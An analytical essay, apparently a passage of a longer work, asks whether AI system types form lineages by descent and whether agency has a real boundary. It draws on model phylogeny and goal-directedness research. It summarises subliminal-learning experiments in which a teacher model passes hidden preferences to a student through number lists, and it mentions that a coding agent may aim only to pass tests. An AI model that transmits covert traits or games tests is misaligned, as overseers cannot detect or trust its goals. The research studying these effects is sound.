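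## Do the types appear when systems are grouped by descent?

The example of sharks, tuna and dolphins showed that a cluster can pass every statistical test even if its members don't form a family by descent. So the four types could pass the clustering test and fail a test of descent, or the reverse.

Nobody seems to have tested tools, oracles, task agents and sovereigns this way. But since 2024 researchers have built family trees of AI models with methods borrowed from genetics, and those trees provide much of what someone would need to run such a test.

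### Hennig's rule

Willi Hennig published his method of classifying organisms by descent in German in 1950, and an English translation followed in 1966. By the 1990s it was the dominant school of classification, according to *Phylogenetic Systematics*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes. The method depends on distinguishing homology from analogy. A human arm, a bird's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous because all three derive from the forelimb of one ancestor. The wings of birds and dragonflies are analogous. They evolved separately, by convergence, so their similarity is not evidence of kinship.

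Hennig also set aside many of the homologies. Lizards and crocodiles are both cold-blooded, but so were the distant ancestors they share with birds. Sharing a feature kept from those ancestors doesn't show which two of the three are most closely related. Crocodiles and birds have hearts with four chambers, while lizards have three. Frogs, which branched off earlier, also have three, so four is probably the newer state. The simplest explanation is that an ancestor of crocodiles and birds, but not of lizards, acquired the fourth chamber. Hennig accepted only such shared derived characters as evidence of a group.

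Even these can conflict. Mammals have four-chambered hearts too, but so many other characters place them elsewhere that biologists think their hearts evolved separately. Cladists often settle conflicts by counting. For each possible tree, they work out the smallest number of changes that would produce the characters they observe, and they prefer the tree with the lowest total. This is the principle of parsimony. The consistency index measures how well a single character fits a tree:

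CI = (fewest changes the character needs on any tree) / (fewest changes it needs on this tree)

A yes-or-no character that varies must have changed at least once. If it appeared once and no descendant lost it, the index is 1.

Cladists name only clades because a single cut separates a clade from the rest of the tree. Separating "reptiles" takes a second cut to remove the birds, and the Maryland notes object that the choice of which descendants to leave out is arbitrary.

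### What counts as a parent?

An AI model can inherit from another in several ways, and developers record some of them better than others.

| Link | What the child gets | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, which further training adjusts | Often, for open models |
| Quantization | The parent's weights, rounded to save memory | Often, for open models |
| Merging | A blend of the weights of two or more parents | Often, for open models |
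| Distillation | No weights, only the parent's outputs to learn from | Sometimes |
| Successor version | Anything from the weights to just the name | Rarely, for closed models |

The best records are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and can list the parent of each one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models there. One family, descended from an IBM language model, has 147 members in five generations. The study counts only the parents that developers listed. It therefore places two sizes of the same Qwen model, which the Chinese company Alibaba released together, in different families, because each is listed as a base model.

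The logged links aren't always right. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) compared the weights of models with those of their listed parents. Of 101 listings, two showed no relationship. Several other models were close to the listed parent but much closer to another model. Eight of these listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, although their weights almost exactly matched the base version from which Alibaba had made Qwen3-1.7B. Ritch does not claim that these listings are definitely wrong.

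Outsiders usually have to infer which models a closed model descends from. A tree used to test the four types also needs deployed systems at its tips, so each system has to be placed according to the model it uses.

### Genes made of text

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations. People carry different variants, or alleles, of the same gene, and two closely related populations have the same alleles in similar proportions. PhyloLM treats each language model as a population, each context (the opening of a text) as a gene, and the tokens (fragments of text) that the model might produce next as alleles. Asking a model to continue one opening 32 times is like sampling 32 people from a population.

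Let P_A(t | c) be the share of model A's attempts that continue context c with token t. The similarity of models A and B is

S(A, B) = Σ P_A(t | c) P_B(t | c) / √[Σ P_A(t | c)² × Σ P_B(t | c)²]

where each sum covers every context and every token. The distance between the models is −log S.

Suppose there is one context, "I like". Model A continues it with "chocolate" three times in four and "music" one time in four, while model B does the opposite. The top of the fraction is 3/16 + 3/16 = 0.375 and the bottom is 0.625, so S = 0.6 and the distance is about 0.51. Identical models would have a distance of 0.

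The contexts have to be moderately hard to predict. Every model continues "May the force be with" with "you", so that opening can't distinguish them. Yax and colleagues made their contexts by taking lines from collections of mathematics and computer code and cutting them off partway through. They found that 128 contexts, with 32 continuations of each, gave a good balance between accuracy and the computation required. Because models divide words into tokens differently, they compare only the first four characters of each continuation.

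PhyloLM turned the distances into trees by neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics. Its first test used five models descended from Mistral 7B, whose relationships to one another had been disclosed by their makers. It recovered the true tree exactly with the mathematics contexts, but with the code contexts it found the right branches and misplaced the root. When applied to 111 open and 45 closed models, it placed most of them in their known families.

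A strict cladist would object that PhyloLM treats overall similarity as descent. Its distance measure counts all matching continuations equally, whether two models kept them from a distant ancestor, acquired them from a recent one or learned them separately. Neighbour joining, unlike average linkage, allows for lineages that change at different speeds, but it can't distinguish inheritance from convergence. Convergence is the likely reason that three model families from different makers, OPT, Pythia and part of Falcon, are mixed together in the tree. Yax and colleagues point out that the makers trained them on versions of the same web crawl.

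Yax and colleagues mention two other difficulties. Biologists' trees put living species at the tips and extinct ancestors at the forks. Mistral 7B is still in use alongside its descendants, and the method puts them all at the tips. Chat products also add their own text to the user's prompt, so two models may not receive the same "gene". The second difficulty matters more now that most leading models are available only through chat interfaces. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which ran PhyloLM on 30 newer models, notes that the first characters of their output are mostly the opening of a reply.

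### Trees from weights

Ritch's method, Spanner, compares two models by their weights instead of their outputs. It measures the distance between them as an angle, which is 0 for an exact copy and close to π/2, or 1.57, for models with nothing in common. Fine-tuned models had a median distance of 0.14 from their parents.

| Pair of models | Spanner (weights) | PhyloLM (outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, same developer | 1.568 | 0.779 |
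| Unrelated, different developers | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Two models that a company trained separately look related when compared by their outputs, even though their weights show no relationship. A developer tends to reuse its data and training methods, which is enough to make the models behave alike.

Ritch also built trees for 117 models with documented histories and looked for 49 clades in Hennig's sense, each consisting of a model and all its documented descendants. Spanner recovered 40 of them and PhyloLM 20, each with the better of two tree-building methods. Most of the 117 models belong to the Qwen series, so the scores might differ for other series.

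Spanner is also a distance, so Hennig's objection applies to it in principle. But convergence is less of a threat in practice, because separately trained models don't end up with similar weights by chance. Spanner is more likely to miss a shared ancestor than to suggest a false one. Ritch followed two training runs of a small model that started with identical weights and used nearly the same text. The distance between them grew from 0 to 1.55, almost the maximum. Enough further training can therefore erase the evidence of a common ancestor, so a heavily retrained successor could appear unrelated to the model it came from.

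Other recent trees have similar strengths and gaps. The tree in *LLM DNA* (2025), which compares how models function, generally places model families in order of release without using dates. But models of the same age may resemble each other because they are about equally capable. The distance between two models also has no direction, so it can't show which is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses this problem using five test trees of seven to nine models.

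### Which traits follow the tree?

A family tree is useful for classification only if traits mostly pass from parent to child. Laufer and colleagues checked whether they do, using the licences, languages, tasks and other details listed with models on Hugging Face. Models in the same family resembled each other more than models picked at random.

But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, and random mutation would produce the opposite. If a tenth of each child's traits change at random, the child matches its parent on 90% of traits, while two siblings both keep the parent's version of only 81%. Siblings can be closer to each other only if the same changes tend to occur in both. For example, fine-tuned models often drop languages other than English, and about 30% of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation.

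Many of the siblings' developers had the same aims or used the same software, which could explain such matches. A cladist who had only the traits might instead infer an extra ancestor for the siblings. These traits describe the models' paperwork more than the models themselves, so the finding may not extend to behaviour. It still suggests that repeated change in the same direction is common in AI, and that a shared new feature is weaker evidence of common descent than it would be in animals.

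Some traits follow descent closely. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) examines the ability to work with both images and text, using a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face. Of 1,063 fine-tuned models with this ability, 94.5% came from parents that already had it. Only 50 of the 22,928 models fine-tuned from text-only parents acquired it, about one in 460. Image-and-text models still don't form a single clade on the recorded links, because about 60% of them have no recorded parent and so appear as the start of new lines. Some of those must have unrecorded ancestors, since developers often build such models around an existing text model.

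A model needs extra trained components to see images, and a child model inherits them with the weights. The ability to act on the world is partly inherited too, because developers train models to use a command line or a browser, and that skill is also in the weights. But a deployed system can act only if the software around the model allows it, and a developer can change that software in an afternoon. So there is less reason to expect the four types to follow the family tree.

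### Counting the changes

A small test can use four systems from two companies. ChatGPT as OpenAI launched it in 2022 and Anthropic's Claude chat window as it was in 2023 only answered, while OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Code act. The companies haven't published full family trees, so I assume that each company's two systems descend from its own earlier models, which gives a tree with two pairs, one for each company. The counts below are new calculations.

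The character is whether the system acts. Each pair contains one system that acts and one that doesn't, so the character must have changed at least once in each pair, whether or not the systems' ancestors acted.

| Ancestors | Changes needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All only answered | Operator and Claude Code each gain action | 2 |
| All acted | ChatGPT and the Claude chat window each lose it | 2 |
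| Only Anthropic's own ancestor acted | Operator gains it, Anthropic's line gains it, the Claude chat window loses it | 3 |

This tree requires at least two changes. A tree that grouped the two agents together would require only one, so the consistency index is 1/2 = 0.5, the lowest possible score for four systems, two of which are agents.

The first two rows are equally parsimonious, but we can use the systems' history to choose between them. Earlier language models only produced text, and both chat windows came before the agents. The ability to act therefore appeared twice, which makes "agent" a polyphyletic group, like animals with wings. "Oracle" is paraphyletic, because it includes the ancestors but only those descendants that didn't gain the ability to act. Its members share only what they kept from those ancestors, as lizards and crocodiles share cold blood.

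We can test whether the two agents belong together instead by counting the changes each tree needs and preferring the tree that needs fewer. Suppose each company's pair also shares three characters from that company's earlier models, such as the way they divide words into tokens. The company tree needs five changes, one for each of these characters and two for action. The agent tree needs seven, two for each of these characters and one for action. With only one company character, the trees would tie at three changes each, and with more than one, the company tree would need fewer.

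Four systems are a tiny sample, and choosing companies that make one chat system and one agent guaranteed the result. If the two agents were placed at random on the tree, they would land in different pairs two times out of three. But the claim that agents form a clade covers all agents, so two separate origins are enough to refute it. Adding companies that each make both types worsens the fit, because a tree with n companies needs at least n changes and the index falls to 1/n, or 0.2 for five companies.

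The count also assumes that the two companies' models share an ancestor, which may be too generous. If each company trained its first model from scratch, their weights have no common ancestor, and neither do their agents. Sovereigns, like task agents, don't form a single group by descent. Grace's readers listed both a trading system and a self-driving car as sovereigns, and there is no reason to think the two descend from the same program.

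### Is "tool" like "invertebrate"?

Zoologists once divided animals into vertebrates and invertebrates. Vertebrates are a clade, but invertebrates are all the animals that lack a backbone, and some of them, such as starfish, are more closely related to vertebrates than to other invertebrates, such as snails.

The definition of a tool has the same form, because it requires only that the makers did not set out to build something that pursues goals. That covers pocket calculators, spreadsheets, Google Maps and perhaps the original ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is more closely related to Operator, which isn't a tool, than to the calculator.

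Members of a group defined by a missing trait usually don't lack it for the same reason. Vertebrates have backbones because their common ancestor had one, but no event explains why wasps, snails and jellyfish don't. Similarly, no single decision made calculators and route planners free of goals. Their makers were solving other problems. Wilkins calls such a group "the trash left over after you take out the groups that interest you" in *objecting to the prevailing tide*, a post on Evolving Thoughts, and adds that the criteria for removing the interesting group are subjective. Bostrom and Karnofsky were interested in machines with goals, and "tool" covers the remaining machines.

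Some absences do mark a real group. The ancestors of snakes had legs, for example, and later snakes inherited the loss of them. If a company took a capable agent and trained the pursuit of goals out of it, and other developers then built on the result, those systems would form a clade identifiable by its lack of goals. The tools Karnofsky proposed were closer to these systems than to a calculator, since he wanted people to leave out the goals on purpose. Tools that lack goals by design might therefore be a better candidate for a real kind than tools that lack them by default, although the name covers both.

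Tools might also share a positive trait, such as close human oversight. But Grace placed genies high on oversight too, so oversight can't set tools apart.

### Mayr's grades and Rieppel's clades

Ernst Mayr, who classified crocodiles with the reptiles, would not have rejected a group merely because it was paraphyletic. He considered reptiles a grade, a level of organization that birds no longer share. The position still has defenders, including Hörandl and Stuessy (2010) in *Paraphyletic groups as natural units of biological classification*.

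Mayr's argument could justify keeping "oracle" as a group, since agents arose from systems that only answer. But a taxonomist would have to judge that adding a command line and a loop was as large a change as the one from crocodile-like ancestors to birds. The argument doesn't justify "agent", which has several separate origins, because evolutionary taxonomists rejected such groups much as cladists do.

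The palaeontologist Olivier Rieppel connected clades with natural kinds, which he thought of as clusters of properties that some process keeps together. No single property has to be present in every member. Assis and Brigandt explain in *Homology* that for groups such as spiders, this process is common descent. Spiders inherit spinnerets along with many other features, so we can infer a lot about an animal from knowing that it is a spider.

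This explains why clades are informative, but other groups may be informative too. Boucher's *Cladism, Monophyly and Natural Kinds* separates two claims that people often treat as one: that biologists should classify organisms only into clades, and that only clades are real. Someone can accept the first and deny the second. So although "agent" and "oracle" fail Hennig's test and are therefore not families, they could still be kinds if something other than descent, such as the demands of the job, keeps their properties together.

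### When branches join

Grouping by descent assumes that lineages split and never rejoin, which isn't quite true even in nature. A bacterium can pass a small ring of DNA to an unrelated bacterium, and some of these rings carry genes for resisting antibiotics. The resistant bacteria in a hospital may belong to several species, although they all got the gene from one source. Biologists can draw one tree for the cells and a different one for the gene.

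Ritch draws the same comparison for language models, whose lineages "are not trees". He found that an even blend of Qwen3-1.7B and its base version was about equally far from both, at distances of 0.143 to 0.146, but a tree can attach the blend to only one. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of resemblance, partly because merges are much rarer than other links. They expect that if merging becomes common, nearly all models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected family.

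There is a way to measure how far a set of distances departs from a tree. Any four models can be divided into two pairs in three ways. For each way, add the distances within the two pairs. On a perfect tree the two largest sums are equal, so

δ = (largest − middle) / (largest − smallest)

is 0. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for AlphaGo, ChatGPT, Claude and Waymo give sums of 8, 10 and 12, so δ is 0.5, another sign that neither of the rival trees for those systems was much good. Within a documented lineage, Ritch's distances give an average δ of only 0.03, so a tree fits well there. Across lineages the average is 0.27. Merging needn't be the reason, because unrelated models are all about equally far apart, and δ then depends mostly on noise.

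Distillation is harder to place on a tree. Ritch measured 11 distilled models, whose median distance from the models they started as was 0.48. For the four whose teachers' weights were available, the median distance from the teacher was 1.57, the same as between unrelated models. So judged by weights, a student doesn't descend from its teacher. Ritch recommends adding PhyloLM to detect a teacher's influence, but his own figures give little support for that. By PhyloLM's measure, the students were no closer to their teachers than the base models were before distillation, although seven cases are too few to be sure.

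Transfer of this kind could change what the parsimony count means. The count is two gains of the ability to act, but that doesn't establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic invented their agents independently. Engineers read each other's papers, and most products in the AI Agent Index support the same standard for connecting models to tools. If one company copied the other's design, the ability to act spread the way antibiotic resistance spreads between bacteria. Agents still wouldn't be a clade of models, but the features they share would come from the same source.

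### What family membership predicts

Yax and colleagues used PhyloLM's distances to predict scores on six benchmarks. They trained the predictor on every family but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each family. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, and the predictions accounted for about 48% of the variation. The correlation averaged 0.64 within single families.

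These predictions are useful, but they don't show that descent predicts performance. The predictor's training data included no close relatives of the models it was tested on, so it must have relied on resemblances between unrelated models. Its success fits phenetics, which groups by overall similarity, better than cladistics, which groups by descent.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which one model passes a trait to another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Sometimes the student has acquired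 the teacher's preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

Later work supports a weaker version of that finding. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the experiment on small open models called Pythia. They counted a student as a success if it was more likely to name the animal than every student in a control group.

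| Teacher and student | Students that succeeded | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The contrast was smaller in a second family, OLMo, where the median gains were 9.6 and 2.5 points.

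Results are mixed for transfer between model families from different developers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million lists of numbers. After training on these lists, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model, from Meta, did so in only a few percent.

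The advantage of sharing a base model also depends on what the student learns from. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, instead of from numbers the teacher had written. In 13 of 30 pairings, a teacher built on a different base model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built on the student's own.

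The effect can be fragile too. Nief and colleagues taught a Qwen model to favour wolves, and it named them about 50% of the time when the test used the same standing instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it named them 13% of the time, compared with 9% before any training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when training all the weights.

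Most of these experiments concern models' preferences for particular animals, and many use small models, so they are weak evidence about dangerous goals in large ones. They do suggest that when a trait lies in the weights, a system's family is a better guide than its type to which other systems share the trait. If researchers found that Claude Code had picked up an odd preference from text that another model wrote, they would have more reason to check the Claude chat window, if it ran on the same weights, than to check Operator, even though Operator is a task agent like Claude Code and the chat window is an oracle.

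## Is there a real boundary between agents and other systems?

Agents don't form a group by common descent, but they might still share a set of properties because pursuing a goal requires them. If so, the division between systems that pursue goals and systems that don't could be real even if the fourfold scheme isn't. Task agents and sovereigns would count as agents, most tools would not, and an oracle's classification would depend on how it works internally.

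An observer can fit a goal to any process, which makes it hard to draw a boundary between agents and other systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, and a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of doing so. The same problem arises mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goal by looking for a reward that its behaviour would maximize. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because no other behaviour would earn more.

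The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating something as an agent is justified when it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives. We can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, which he called taking the physical stance. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to the prediction. Few people could predict a chess program's moves from its circuits, but anyone can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it is trying to win. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

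*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one. Biologists accepted genes on similar grounds, decades before they knew what genes were made of, so usefulness to an observer may be a stronger basis for a real division than it seems.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a probability. A device description is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is too cold, start heating". An agent description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let M(device) be the probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over all of them and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. M(agent) is the same average over the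 possible goals. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, and the possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device descriptions made its path over 200 million times more probable than the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times more probable than the device descriptions did, so the probability that it was an agent was 0.999.

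That figure measures confidence in the classification, not degree of agency. It is also relative, so an explanation can get a high probability just because the other fits worse. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device, though neither explanation described it well.

The answer depends on the prior probabilities. Someone who initially thought agents were a thousand times rarer than devices would end up at about even odds for the magenta path. The answer depends even more on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The agent explanation was favored by a factor of about 700 trillion if agents could change goals, but the device explanation was favored by a factor of about a trillion if each agent had to keep one goal throughout.

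Allowing more complicated devices also moves the boundary between agents and devices, because a device could then be a program that contains a planner. Orseau and colleagues note that under one way of weighting programs, everything might look like an agent, because planning adds nothing to the complexity of an agent description. They suggest penalizing complicated goals more heavily to compensate.

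### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a test based on actual behaviour could therefore mistake the rock for an agent. Their test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit passes because it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it, while the rock fails because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

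Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and gives the mouse many trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left.

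A real decision responds to changes in its effects and stops responding when it has no effects. In the full procedure, the experimenter changes one part of the environment at a time, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes. The experimenter then cuts the link between the choice and its effects, for example by moving the mouse at random whatever it chooses. If the rule still changes with the location of the cheese, the mouse wasn't changing it to get cheese.

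This test gives a yes or a no. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, but the finished system doesn't, because training has stopped. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition under the name "functional agency".

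The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model omits the outcome the system ultimately aims for, the procedure identifies the causes of that outcome as the goals. The number of agents also depends on the model's level of detail. Some learning systems have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how good they will be. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents, while a coarser model contains one.

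### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree, which they considered closer to Dennett's view. They also found the causal test partly arbitrary. Someone must mark certain variables as "mechanisms", and the test can detect an agent in one diagram of a system but not in an equivalent diagram without those marks.

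Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a goal with some degree of reliability, β, but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the second prediction gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If there are n possible actions, then

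MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(action taken) − log(1/n)]

Suppose a mouse has cheese on one side and goes toward it 80% of the time. With the best-fitting β, the predicted probability is also 80%, and the average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

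We can apply this formula to the broken thermostat. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm half the time, and each minute a thermostat turns the heater on or off. The scores below are new calculations for a single decision.

| Goal considered | Working thermostat | Thermostat stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the room near 20° | 0.69 | 0 |
| Make the room as hot as possible | 0 | 0.69 |
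| Any preference about temperature | 0.69 | 0.69 |

MEG separates the two thermostats only if we name the goal in advance. If we allow every preference about temperature, the stuck thermostat looks just as goal-directed as the working one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge an even more extreme case, in which any system that never acts at random gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They therefore advise defining goals by outcomes beyond the system's own actions, and say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

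MEG also rises with the number of decisions. By the same calculation, a working thermostat that makes one decision a minute scores about 364,000 in a year, while a coding agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each among ten options, can score at most about 2,300. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system has a goal. A year of correct switching provides a lot of that evidence, but it doesn't make the thermostat more of an agent.

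For the same reason, the score is lower when a goal is easier to reach. In one experiment, a program crossed a grid to reach a goal area beside a cliff. It always followed the best possible policy, but its score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the goal area grew from one square to three, because more policies would then have succeeded.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse's cheese is replaced by a black hole. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so pursuing the black hole looks the same as wandering at random. This seems less damaging to maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) than they suggest, because MEG is zero when every action has the same result, and the mouse's behavior in such a case offers no evidence of a goal.

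Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food. A coding agent that passes every test may be trying to write a correct program or merely to pass the tests. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until a test is wrong, so an observer who has seen only correct tests can't tell which goal the agent has. That doesn't show that it has no goal.

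### Four systems under three criteria

The next table applies the criteria to a thermostat, a route planner, a chat model and a coding agent that works for hours. The first two thermostat entries follow the published discussions. The other entries are judgements, not measurements.

| | Agent or device (Orseau) | Adapts to changed effects (Kenton) | Predictable from a goal (MacDermott) |
|---|---|---|---|
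| Thermostat | Close call | No, unless its designers are included | Fully, for holding a temperature |
| Route planner | Agent, if devices are simple rules | Yes for calculated travel time, no for arrival | Highly, for short journeys |
| Chat model | Agent, if "give a helpful answer" is precise enough to predict from | Depends on what counts as adapting | Depends on which effects on the reader we measure |
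| Coding agent | Agent | Probably, within a single run | Highly, for passing tests |

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its rule and goal are about equally simple to state. The other systems are harder to describe as devices. For example, a full list of a route planner's answers would be far longer than a statement of its goal, "find the quickest route."

The route planner passes the causal test for one outcome but not for another. If a bridge closes and the map data include the closure, the planner chooses another route, but not in order to get anyone to their destination, because it would do the same if every driver ignored its directions. It does pass for the travel time it calculates, because it would have no basis for choosing if every route had the same calculated time. The planner is therefore an agent with respect to its map but not the road, which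 is close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool.

The coding agent can observe the effects of its actions. Suppose an experimenter changes the setup so that an edit that normally speeds up a program slows it down instead. The agent runs the program, sees the result, undoes the edit and tries something else. But its weights haven't changed, so a strict reader of Kenton and colleagues could say that the same fixed policy has received a new input. Abel and colleagues argue that both readings are legitimate. Whether a rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive depends on whether we count any change in output or only changes in the rule. The same question applies to a chat model, but it can usually observe the effects of its answers only if the user reports them.

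Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame, meaning a set of choices about where the system ends, what causes its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some choices predict better than others, and they themselves suggest choosing a frame by its predictive power. Some verdicts may also hold in nearly every reasonable frame. For example, the coding agent counts as an agent under all three criteria on most readings. The thermostat's result changes with small changes in the question, but a boundary could be real and still have unclear cases near it.

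### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated goal-directedness from ability. A model that fails a task may not be trying, or may not be capable of it. They therefore compared each model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its skills:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable with its skills − random)

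Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17.5 cm, and it builds a tower of 17 cm. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill would allow, which is 2/2.5 = 0.8. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

Researchers tested eight models, all since superseded, in March and April 2025. They estimated each model's skills by giving it the parts of a task separately. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that each block should probably be measured several times, but the model then measured each one only once. Most models fell short of a full score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

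The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that had learned in training to finish quickly might score badly because it was pursuing speed instead.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

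The useless key shows how hard it can be to identify a goal from behaviour. The model might have had a second goal of collecting keys, or only a habit of fetching them. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity. They found a rough map there of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may be sensible given an inaccurate map, so measures based only on behaviour can underrate a system that pursues its goal with false beliefs.

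### Is agency a matter of degree?

Recent surveys tend to treat agency as a matter of degree. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the features people associate with agents. They group tests for it under five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. They also observe that leading companies define agents differently, with OpenAI emphasizing doing tasks independently and Anthropic emphasizing a model's control over its own process.

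Measuring agency on several dimensions doesn't produce a single ranking of systems. A thermostat may run for years without instructions, which gives it more autonomy than a chat model, and it acts directly on its surroundings. But the chat model is much better at forming and understanding objectives. To decide which is more of an agent, someone has to weight the dimensions, as with the four scales Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used.

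Others still look for a sharp line. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent must irreversibly transform the information it receives, and that this transformation must be able to adapt over time. A system that meets this condition may still not be an agent. The condition may also raise the same dispute over what counts as adapting.

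The surveys are weaker evidence against a boundary than they may seem, because people can make a graded scale for almost anything. A zoologist could rate animals from 0 to 5 for how birdlike they are, and bats would score fairly high, but birds would still be a distinct group.

### Where a boundary could still be

A continuous scale can have a boundary in two ways. Systems might cluster at certain points on the scale, with few in between. Or their behaviour might change sharply at some point, as water freezes at 0°C although temperature is continuous.

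To look for bunching, researchers would need to measure many deployed systems on one fine scale, such as the ratio from Everitt and colleagues or the time a system works between instructions. Eight models are far too few. With enough systems, researchers could apply the tests for gaps described earlier. A gap would also need explaining, because it might show only that customers currently want quick answers or finished projects and nothing in between.

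A mathematical result may mark a sharp boundary between agents and other systems. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any system that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment. An experimenter can extract this model by giving the system pairs of incompatible goals and observing which it pursues, because its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. A system that aims only at the immediate result of its next action needn't contain such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to systems that see only part of their environment.

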